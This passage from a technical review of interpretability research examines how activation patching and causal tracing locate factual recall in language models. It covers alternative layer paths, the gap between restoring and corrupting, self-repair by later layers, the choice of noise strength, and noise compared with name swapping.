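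Extra layers sometimes harm real models. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran four models, including Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with layers skipped or repeated. For 34.0% of the problems that a model normally got wrong, a sequence with fewer layer steps gave the right answer. Although the task was mathematics rather than factual recall, and these sequences changed the processing of every token, the result makes it risky to assume that more layers never hurt. Some of the paths in LLaMA and Qwen may therefore contain layers that a fuller search could remove.

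### Other evidence for several routes

Smaller systems allow an exhaustive search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the possible circuits in small networks and found several that reproduced a network's behaviour without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in pretrained models on two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Copying in the neurons' activations from the question about the main character often made the model answer "Simba".

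Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. Among the questions whose answer the group changed, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the logit difference between the two answers was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data, but it is plausible because a small difference is easier to overturn. Searches that test only whether an answer flips may thus find more or fewer routes depending on the size of that difference.

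A fact can also have separate routes for different kinds of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) looked for small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that support one fact in one format, such as an open question or multiple choice. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When they replaced the country's name with placeholder tokens, restoring the set's activations recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy. The training that selected these sets penalized any effect on other formats, so it would have avoided components that all formats share. Each format evidently has some components of its own, but the formats may also have others in common.

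Recall can be distributed without being redundant, and some evidence supports only the claim that it is distributed. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) traced recall of a small set of facts to several mechanisms whose contributions add up to the correct answer. None of these mechanisms is sufficient alone, so a fact recalled this way has no spare route.

### Working routes and the normal route

An alternative path proves only that LLaMA can get from "Angela Merkel" to "German" through a certain set of layers, not that it ever does so without intervention. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the deeper layers contribute in a normal run or are "degenerate remnants of the training process". The same caution applies to the primary path, which they treat as the natural one, because every layer processes the entity in a normal run, and a layer that the model can do without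 may still contribute.

On mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found a shorter working sequence of layers for 71.9% of the problems that the models already solved. When they let Qwen3-8B both skip and repeat layers, at least one sequence succeeded on 92.4% of the easiest problems, while the unmodified model solved 42.3%. So for about half of these problems, a working route existed that the model did not take. However, the search checked sequences against the right answers and could keep trying until one worked. The search for recall paths tries far fewer candidates and has to overcome a competing answer, so chance successes should be rarer, although it also keeps whichever jump succeeds.

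An intervention may even activate a route that normal inputs never use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units, only one of which carries the input to the output. Of the other two, one is dormant and one is disconnected from the output, yet patching a mixture of them has exactly the same effect as patching the working unit. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such dormant routes "hidden pathways".

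In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this happens by holding later MLP neurons within their normal range and measuring how much of the decision was lost. They used unmodified models with up to seven billion parameters, on tasks such as choosing a pronoun or making a verb agree with its subject. None of the ordinary full patches that changed the answer depended on neurons outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring about patching in general, because the check caught at most 2.6% of cases when Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that merely combined normal neuron values in unusual ways. Isolating is also a harsher intervention than the patches they tested, because it gives layer 8 a state that comes straight from layer 4.

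### What a defender of a definite site can accept

A defender of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis can mostly accept the primary paths. These end on average within the first sixth of LLaMA's layers and the first quarter of Qwen's, close to the range of layers 3 to 8 that Meng and colleagues selected in GPT-J. Under their hypothesis, a fact could already draw on several layers in that range and one layer could replace another, which is roughly what the gaps and hybrids show. Meng and colleagues also proposed that MLP layers do the lookup, but locking and isolating can't test this because they treat attention and MLP as one layer. The deep alternative paths lie outside the range, but they show only that recall can use such layers, not that it needs them.

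Other results also point to early processing at the name. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* reports that putting the subject's early-layer states into later layers made attention extract the right attribute up to 50% less often. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one entity. For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the best candidate was in layers 0 to 5. In 131 cases, reversing the neuron's sign damaged recall about its own entity and largely spared recall about others. They also replaced the name with a placeholder and activated the neuron there. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron.

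Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which makes the result look stronger, and the causal evidence was weaker in Qwen3-8B and other model families. The neurons also seem to identify the entity rather than hold any particular fact about it. Recognition could therefore be tightly localized while the facts come from several layers. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as giving access to distributed circuits.

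Later tokens often read the entity before its processing is complete. This finding is harder to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention only has to fetch a finished result from the name. In half of LLaMA's primary paths and nearly two thirds of Qwen's, the answer also depends on what a later token reads along the way.

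## The case that the result depends on the question asked

Meng and colleagues restored correct answers that the model had lost when noise was added, while Hochman and colleagues removed parts of runs that already gave correct answers. On Heimersheim and Nanda's view, there is no reason to expect both methods to identify the same layers. A patching result describes the effect of one intervention, so two interventions on the same fact can give different results and both be correct.

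The choice of prompts already affects what patching finds. If one run processes "The Colosseum is in" and the other "The Louvre is in", patching finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark. If the second run instead processes the Colosseum sentence in Italian, patching finds the parts that track the language. It may miss the parts that recall the city, because both runs can use the same ones.

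### Restoring and corrupting

Causal tracing patches activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether a clean activation is sufficient for the answer, while the reverse experiment, noising, tests whether it is necessary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels its denoising mode "sufficiency" and its noising mode "necessity".

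Small circuits show how far the two can diverge. Let A and B be components of a model, each with the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A third component, C, reads both and sets the logit difference between the right and wrong answer, according to one of three rules:

- Both required: the logit difference is 10 × A × B.
- Either will do: it is 10 times the larger of A and B.
- Contributions add: it is 5 × A + 5 × B.

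Under every rule, the clean run scores 10 and the corrupted run scores 0. The table shows the results of patching A alone, which are the same as for patching B alone.

| Rule | Score after restoring A in the corrupted run | Gain | Score after corrupting A in the clean run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Either will do | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Contributions add | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

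Patching C gives a gain or loss of 10 under every rule. When A and B are both required, a researcher who restores one component at a time will find only C, while one who corrupts one at a time will find A, B and C. When either A or B is enough, restoring will find all three and corrupting will find only C. If a model recalls a fact through two independent routes that are both normally active, restoring can reveal each route, but corrupting either one alone will seem to do no harm.

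In real circuits, one component often depends on another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting either component breaks the answer. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its clean output already includes the effect of the head. Restoring the head alone does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. A blank area in a causal trace therefore doesn't mean that the model can do without the components there.

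Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived a formula for the gap. Write S(A, rest) for the score when A and the rest of the model each receive either clean or corrupted input. Then

gain from restoring = S(clean, corrupted) − S(corrupted, corrupted)

loss from corrupting = S(clean, clean) − S(corrupted, clean)

interaction = loss from corrupting − gain from restoring

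For the three rules in the table, the interaction is 10, −10 and 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. Patching in either direction therefore gives nearly the same result when the prompts are nearly identical.

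They measured the interaction in GPT-2 small on a much-studied name-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Several attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the prompt. Restoring one of them raised the logit difference between the two names by 2.575, more than restoring any of the model's other 143 heads did. Corrupting the same head lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth.

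Across tasks and models, the rank correlation between the two directions ranged from 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, to 0.10 for a number comparison in GPT-2 XL. These results show that the gap can be large, but none of the tasks was factual recall, so they don't show how large it is for facts.

### Freezing or recomputing the later layers

When a researcher removes a component from a working run, the measured effect also depends on whether later layers recompute or stay frozen at their normal outputs. Suppose an attention layer at the last token adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle", and a later layer normally adds 1 but adds 4 if the attention layer's contribution is missing. Together they normally add 6. If the researcher removes the attention layer and lets the later layer recompute, the total is 4, a loss of 2. If the later layer is frozen, the total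 is 1, a loss of 5.

Both losses are correct, but they measure different things. Let S be the logit of the answer, c the component's normal output and c′ its replacement. Then

total contribution = S(normal run) − S(run with c′, later layers recomputed)

direct contribution = S(normal run) − S(run with c′, later layers frozen)

self-repair = direct contribution − total contribution

In the example, self-repair is 5 − 2 = 3. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct contribution needs no second run:

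direct contribution = w · (c − c′) / σ

Here w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the answer's logit, and σ is a scaling factor held at its value from the normal run. Many papers call these quantities the total and direct effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) calls the remainder, total minus direct, the indirect effect. These terms mean something else in causal tracing, where the total effect compares the clean run with the corrupted one.

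In factual recall, an MLP layer at the last subject token can influence the answer only through attention, which carries its output to the end of the prompt. If everything later is frozen, the layer's direct contribution under the formula is exactly zero, however important the layer is. Freezing can be informative at that token only when some later components are left unfrozen, as in Meng and colleagues' severed runs.

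### How much later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair on factual prompts. They took 1,209 prompts from CounterFact and a model with seven billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, then proceeded as follows:

1. Run each prompt normally and compute the direct contribution of every attention and MLP layer, at the last token, to the logit of the model's top prediction.
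2. Replace one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers recompute. Repeat with 15 such replacements, since single ones give noisy results.
3. Compute the direct contributions of the later layers again and add up the changes.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, lowered it less after the removal. These responses were strongest in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed layer's direct contribution and the later response explained 92% of the variance.

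Removing early layers did a lot of damage even though their direct contribution was close to zero, because later layers build on their output. Ranking layers by direct contribution would therefore put the early layers near the bottom, and ranking by total contribution would undervalue the middle layers.

The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, so practice at coping with missing parts can't explain the result. But the measurements cover only the last token of the prompt. They show that removing an attention layer can hide most of its contribution there, but not whether the model also compensates for lost MLP outputs at the subject's name.

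Some self-repair happens without any layer taking over another's work. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number σ proportional to the vector's length, a step called normalisation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed that removing a head tends to shorten this vector, because important heads often point the same way as the rest of it. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains. If no other component follows the head, the answer's logit z changes by

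Δz = (σ/σ′ − 1) × z − (σ/σ′) × D

where D is the head's direct contribution and σ′ the divisor after the removal. Take invented values of z = 15, D = 0.5 and σ/σ′ = 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in length has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several model families on ordinary text and examined the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most. Averaged over many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this figure as a rough guide because the fractions were so erratic that they had to cap them between 0 and 100%. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If half of a head's contribution is repaired, for example, 30% of the contribution is 60% of the repair. Under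 either interpretation, normalisation leaves a good part of the repair unexplained.

Part of the rest came from a few MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 although nothing has replaced the head. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

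### Evidence from newer models

Recent measurements suggest that much of this response already occurs in the undisturbed model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models with seven to nine billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, judge whether factual statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite verdict.

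Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the size of the intervention. For 52 of these, support for the right verdict rose as the original signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 but raised it by 0.47 after a full swap. The intermediate steps show a gradual change, although the two end points alone might suggest that a backup had switched on.

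Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in another activation doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector the way deleting one does.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output. Doubling the previous layer's output strengthened the reversal. Removing that output could turn the reversal into a boost, mostly in the early layers. GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so conclusions about compensation drawn from GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

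These results also make freezing harder to interpret. If a later layer normally cancels part of a component's contribution, freezing that layer preserves the cancellation even after the contribution is removed. The measured loss is then larger than what the component added to the answer. Recomputing the layer removes both the contribution and its cancellation, but the result also includes any genuine backup, so neither procedure gives a single true measure of the component's importance.

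### Whether the view can excuse any result

This argument may seem too convenient, because it could let researchers explain away any experiment that conflicts with their claim about where recall happens. If the layer they favour turns out to be dispensable, they can say that other layers compensated. If restoring that layer has no effect, they can say that other components must be restored with it.

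But each of these explanations can be tested with a further experiment. If later components compensate for a removal, their contribution should rise after it, and freezing them should expose the loss they had offset. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using the names task in GPT-2 small. Removing three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those eight at their normal outputs then lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing eight heads chosen by their own method, which looks for components that become more important after the removal, lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a spread larger than that average. When they held normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth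 in importance, so rescaling was not the main cause.

Predictions from the toy circuits can also be tested. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted connections in GPT-2 small by whether corrupting, restoring or both had revealed them. They then removed one or two connections to the same component. Where only corrupting had revealed the connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if all are required. Where both directions had revealed them, removing two did much more damage, as expected if contributions add. The sorting guaranteed neither result. Where only restoring had revealed the connections, removing one did little damage, but this is weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues defined the group in almost the same way.

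Some predictions fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found four backup heads with a negative interaction, the sign expected when either of two components is enough on its own. If these heads stood in for the name movers, corrupting them should have mattered more once the name movers were gone. For three of the four, it made almost no difference. A negative interaction alone therefore doesn't identify a backup, and the toy circuits are only a first approximation to the real one.

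Studies don't always find compensation, either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for telling living from non-living things, then searched the remaining connections for a replacement. It found almost nothing in any of four models, though the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

The alternative paths found by Hochman and colleagues do not invalidate Meng and colleagues' traces, but they count against the stronger claim that factual recall must go through one particular set of layers. To defend that claim by arguing that later layers compensate for the intervention, someone would first need to identify the layers that respond and show that the model no longer gives the answer when they are frozen.

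The objection still applies when a researcher decides what a result was meant to test only after seeing it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish exploratory patching, which tries components one at a time to form a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which corrupts everything outside the proposed circuit and checks that the model still answers correctly. Even the well-studied names circuit passes this test only in part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. But when the 26 are already corrupted, corrupting the other 118 raises it by 1.08, so whether those 118 heads help or hurt depends on whether the 26 are intact.

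## How strong the corrupting noise should be

The fraction of performance that a patch recovers depends on how badly the corrupted run fails. If the noise is weak, the model still gives the right answer and the patch has nothing to restore. Very strong noise produces vectors at the subject's positions that are unlike any in training, so the model may respond to a patch differently than it would during normal recall. Most studies set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did for GPT-2 XL.

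### How far noise turns an embedding

An embedding in GPT-2 XL consists of 1,600 numbers. Suppose they average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which makes the embedding about σ√1600 = 40σ long. Causal tracing adds an independent random number with standard deviation kσ to each of them, so the noise is about k times as long as the embedding. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector. By Pythagoras, the noisy embedding is then √(1 + k²) times as long as the original, and the cosine of the angle between the two is

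cosine = 1 / √(1 + k²)

| Noise strength k | Cosine with the original | Angle | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 27° | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63° | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 72° | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 76° | 4.1 |

GPT-2 rescales each vector to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer, so the noise's effect on an embedding's direction probably matters more than its effect on length. Noise of one standard deviation turns the embedding by 45°, while increasing the noise from three to four standard deviations adds only 4°. These angles are approximate because real embeddings vary in length and don't average exactly zero.

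Even at k = 3, a program that knew the vocabulary could usually identify the original token from its noisy embedding. The inner product of the noisy vector with the original token's embedding has an expected value of 1,600σ². For an unrelated token, the expected value is zero and the standard deviation is about 126σ², so the original token stands out by more than twelve standard deviations. Tokens with similar embeddings would narrow this margin. The model presumably fails to identify the name because its training never required it to do so from noisy embeddings.

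Arora's replication, *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (2023), includes an example of this failure. Arora gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise at the usual strength to the four tokens of the landmark's name. The probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.976 to 0.026. The two most likely continuations were "Los" and "San", at about 3% each, followed by "Seattle", "Toronto" and "Chicago". The noise kept the model from identifying the landmark, but the model still used "downtown" to predict a city.

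### The checks behind the usual setting

Meng and colleagues tried noise of one standard deviation and found that the average total effect became very small. The clean and corrupted runs differed so little that the researchers could hardly detect the indirect effect of any single location.

They also tried noise drawn uniformly from the range −3σ to 3σ. Its effects were smaller than those of the usual noise, but large enough to trace. This may be because a uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of 3σ/√3, or about 1.7σ, which puts the noisy embedding at 60° to the original.

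A third kind of noise had the same mean and covariance as the embeddings. Its total variance equals that of the one-standard-deviation noise, yet it too produced effects large enough to trace. This could be because, unlike the one-standard-deviation noise, it varies most in the directions in which tokens differ most and shifts every embedding by the average embedding. The multiple of σ therefore doesn't fully describe the damage. Meng and colleagues call their method robust to the choice of noise, but for these alternatives they comment only on the size of the effects, not on the layer at which they peak.

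Anyone repeating the experiment also has to know whether a quoted noise value is a variance or a standard deviation. Meng and colleagues write the noise as N(0; ν), where ν would normally be the variance, but they set ν to three standard deviations (3σ). For GPT-2 XL, Arora's code multiplies random numbers of unit variance by 0.1346, so this value is a standard deviation and σ is about 0.045. Someone who took 0.1346 for a variance would add noise with a standard deviation of more than 8σ.

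For the larger models, Meng and colleagues give ν as 0.025 in GPT-J and 0.03 in GPT-NeoX, chosen to match the size of the embeddings. The GPT-J value is hard to reconcile with the usual rule of three standard deviations, which comes to 0.094 in the Space Needle example from Hase and colleagues. The noise is about 5σ if 0.025 is a variance, but only 0.8σ if it is a standard deviation, which is weaker than the noise that proved too weak in GPT-2 XL. Measuring the embeddings on different text would change σ somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the discrepancy. The conclusions about GPT-J don't depend on this value, because the later MEMIT paper traced the same model at three standard deviations.

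### Four noise strengths in a recent model

Lu and colleagues provide the main recent test of noise strength. Their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, has 48 layers, each with 128 small MLPs called experts in place of a single large one. A router selects eight of them for each token. The experiment had four stages:

1. They kept 256 facts with a clean logit difference of at least 1, which noise at three standard deviations lowered by at least 0.5.
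2. On half of these facts, they restored the combined output of one layer's experts at the last token of the prompt. They repeated this for every layer and selected layer 44, which recovered the most on average.
3. On the same facts, they looked for a single expert in layer 44. They considered only experts that the router had selected for at least 64 of the 128 facts, so that one or two lucky cases couldn't decide the matter, and chose the one with the highest average recovery, number 69.
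4. They tested both choices on the other 128 facts.

The last stage is needed because the highest of 48 averages is probably partly due to chance. Layer 44 passed the test, raising the logit difference by 0.901 on the new facts, while the next-best layer, 42, raised it by 0.592. In Mixtral, the other model, the selected layer 19 recovered 0.457, but layer 21 recovered 0.496. Mixtral thus seems to have a band of layers with similar effects, none clearly the best.

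Lu and colleagues then kept the layer and the expert fixed in Qwen3 and varied the noise. To restore the expert, they subtracted its contribution in the noisy run from its contribution in the clean run and added the result to the layer's noisy output. The last column below is the average recovery divided by the average drop.

| Noise strength | Drop in logit difference | Recovery from expert 69 | Facts with a positive recovery | Recovered fraction |
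|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.259 | 0.098 | 43% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.909 | 0.406 | 55% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.697 | 0.459 | 66% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.004 | 0.478 | 67% | 8.0% |

Restoring the expert recovers a steady 8% or so of the drop as the noise strength rises from 1 to 4. The raw recovery grows almost fivefold, but the drop grows by nearly the same factor, so the increase is not evidence that the expert becomes more important. Restoring all of layer 44 at strength 3 recovers about 16%, so most of the drop remains in both cases. The drop also levels off, much as the angle does. Strength 2 produces 82% of the drop at strength 4, so in this model the usual setting lies on a plateau, and a strength of 1 lies well below it.

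This stability may not extend to the early site at the subject's name. Lu and colleagues patched the last token of the prompt only a few layers below the output, where a change in the residual stream affects the logits fairly directly. A clean vector at the last subject token must pass through many more layers, and stronger noise could change how those layers respond to it, which would change the recovered fraction.

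They also used only one noise draw per fact. They selected the facts by their drop at strength 3, so some may have dropped little or not at all at strength 1. That would help explain why fewer than half showed a positive recovery at that strength.

### What dividing by the total effect can fix

Dividing by the total effect lets us compare experiments in which noise damaged the answer to different degrees. But when the total effect is small, random changes can look like large recoveries. If noise lowers the logit difference by only 0.1, for example, a random change of 0.05 appears as a 50% recovery.

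Nor does it help in choosing a layer when the experimenter divides averages, as in the table above. At any one noise strength, every layer's average recovery has the same denominator, so the ranking of the layers stays the same. The ranking can change if the experimenter computes a fraction for each fact and then averages the fractions. An invented example with two facts and two layers shows how:

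| Fact | Total effect | Recovery, layer 10 | Recovery, layer 20 | Fraction, layer 10 | Fraction, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 5.25 | 2.03 | 1.13 | 25% | 35% |

Layer 10 has the higher average recovery, but layer 20 has the higher average fraction, because averaging fractions gives the second fact as much weight as the first even though the noise hardly affected it. Weaker noise leaves more facts nearly unaffected, so it could move the apparent peak even if the model's processing were the same.

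The problem also arises at the usual strength of three standard deviations. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models weigh claims from different analysts, corrupted parts of its prompts with noise at this strength and averaged ten draws, but in some conditions the noise still had almost no effect. The study therefore capped its recovery values at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which limits the influence of extreme fractions but can't make up for the noise's weak effect.

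Very strong corruption causes a different problem when the score is a probability. If the right answer has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03, so components that work against the right answer are hard to detect. Zhang and Nanda found that patching missed a known component of this kind in GPT-2 small when they measured probability, but detected it when they measured the logit difference.

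### When the model doesn't know the fact

No noise strength can give a useful trace if the clean run doesn't produce the answer. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. To find out whether the groups of layers involved in recall grow with model depth, they traced the Space Needle prompt in six models from Pythia, a family of open models trained for research. The models ranged from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers.

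Only the largest model gave an informative trace. The other five assigned "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise, so their total effect was close to zero. The grid for the model with 70 million parameters is blank because there was no recall to disrupt, so it isn't evidence that the model spreads the fact over many layers. Stronger noise would also have left the grid blank.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, restoring a vector at any of the three subject tokens in an earlier group of layers brought back much of the probability. In a later group, restoring the vector at "downtown" did the same. The recovery fluctuated from layer to layer within each group, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of noisy, redundant computation. However, they used only one prompt and one noise draw. They kept the draw fixed so that every patched run would start from the same damage, which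 makes the layers comparable. Some of the fluctuation may therefore be specific to that draw, and the only way to find out is to repeat the experiment with others.

### Whether stronger noise selects a different layer

No study appears to have reselected the best layer at each noise strength and compared the results. Lu and colleagues used layer 44 throughout, so their table doesn't show whether another layer was better at strength 1.

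*Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested a much wider range of noise on BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. It multiplied the noise on the image embeddings by factors from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, so that restoration would be neither trivial nor impossible. But it averaged the effects over all layers and tokens when it compared the factors, so the comparison doesn't show whether the peak moved.

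The closest comparison is in an early blog post, *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, which averaged whole traces of GPT-2 XL over about 40 prompts, some factual and some common phrases. The traces looked the same with noise of 0.3 and 1. With noise of 0.1, some patches lowered the probability of the right answer, and the traces for the affected types of prompt looked quite different.

With σ at about 0.045, noise of 0.3 is roughly 7 standard deviations and noise of 1 is roughly 22. These turn the embedding by 81° and 87°, so it is unsurprising that their traces agree. The usual setting of 0.135 is between 0.1 (about 2.2 standard deviations) and 0.3, the range where the traces changed. This is a reason to test the usual setting more carefully, but it is not evidence that the best layer moves, because the traces were compared by eye and most prompts had noise on only one token.

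Such a test would take little compute. Repeating Lu and colleagues' search over 48 layers and 128 facts at four noise strengths takes 24,576 patched runs for each noise draw, and a second series could cover the last subject token. Until someone does this, experimenters can at least plot the total effect against noise strength before tracing, choose a strength where the curve has levelled off, and repeat the trace at a second strength on the same plateau. If the peak moves to a different layer, they have no basis for naming a single layer.

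## Noise, a different name or a neutral value

Random noise of any strength gives the model an input that no text could produce. Researchers can instead replace the subject with another name, so that the corrupted run processes ordinary text such as "The Colosseum is in", or overwrite the subject's embeddings with the same fixed vector in every prompt. A noisy embedding still carries traces of the original name, and another name introduces a competing fact, while a fixed vector contains no information about the prompt.

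### The same layers under noise and name swapping

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with name swapping in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the data of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in a pair concern the same kind of fact and have the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair is about the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple, another about the sports of Honus Wagner and Don Shula. Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the replacement. The model gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0%, and the correct token's logit exceeded that of the other prompt's answer by 6.85.

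They then restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at the last subject token. With noise at the usual strength, the effect had a clear peak near layer 16. With a swapped name, the peak was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high, and the contrast appeared both in probability and in logit difference. GPT-2 large showed it too. (The first three layers also had large effects, which Zhang and Nanda set aside because the first MLP layer of GPT-2 matters for almost any task.)

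A swap may give lower recovered fractions simply because its total effect is larger. Each pair is used in both directions, so the average logit difference is 6.85 before a swap and −6.85 after it, which makes the total effect 13.7. Noise that made the two answers equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0, for a total effect of 6.85.

But restoring an output also gains more after a swap. Suppose the clean MLP output for the Eiffel Tower adds 1 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", the output for the Colosseum adds 1 to the lead of "Rome", and the noisy output favours neither. Restoring the clean output then gains 2 out of 13.7 after a swap and 1 out of 6.85 under noise, which is the same fraction. So if the layers' contributions added up, the two methods would roughly agree. Their disagreement suggests that the effect of an MLP output depends on what else the corrupted run contains.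 After a swap, for example, the other layers still encode the Colosseum, and attention may carry "Rome" to the end of the prompt regardless of the patch.

Zhang and Nanda say they do not consider the noise results illusory or overly inflated, although they warn that noise might produce such results. In their arithmetic experiment, they gave GPT-J two solved problems and an unsolved one, corrupted the numbers in the unsolved problem with noise or by swapping in other numbers, and restored single MLP outputs at the last token. For addition and subtraction, swapping in other numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak, and no fixed correction could convert one kind of result into the other.

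### What noise does to later attention

To see whether noise disrupts the model's normal processing, Zhang and Nanda used the names task in GPT-2 small. They corrupted only the second "John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They either added noise to its embedding or replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer.

Name movers are the heads that copy the answer to the end of the prompt. In 500 clean prompts, they gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, their attention followed the same pattern with the two names exchanged. With noise added, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other.

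A nearly even split would be normal for a model without information about which name was repeated. However, the two names together receive 0.47, less than the correct name alone received in the clean runs. Stronger evidence of a malfunction comes from restoring the outputs of another group of heads, which normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. After a swap, this patch recovered the whole logit difference (a fraction of 1.04) and nearly restored the name movers' attention. Under noise, it recovered only 0.49, and the name movers' attention stayed abnormal. Zhang and Nanda suspect that corrupted information still reaches the name movers by other paths.

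Noise also made one helpful attention head look harmful. This head, in the first layer, detects that a name occurs twice. It reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Noise and swapping identified mostly different heads. Only the heads found by swapping largely matched those reported in earlier studies of the task.

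These results make it plausible that noise also disrupts the attention heads that move information about the city from a landmark's name to the end of the prompt. But they don't explain the higher peak near layer 16. In the names task, disrupted attention made a patch recover less under noise than after a swap, whereas in factual recall, patches recover more under noise. Some other difference between the methods must outweigh the effect of any disrupted attention.

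### How the score changes the picture

The choice of score affects which token appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token of GPT-2 XL's prompts and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the sum for the last subject token by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
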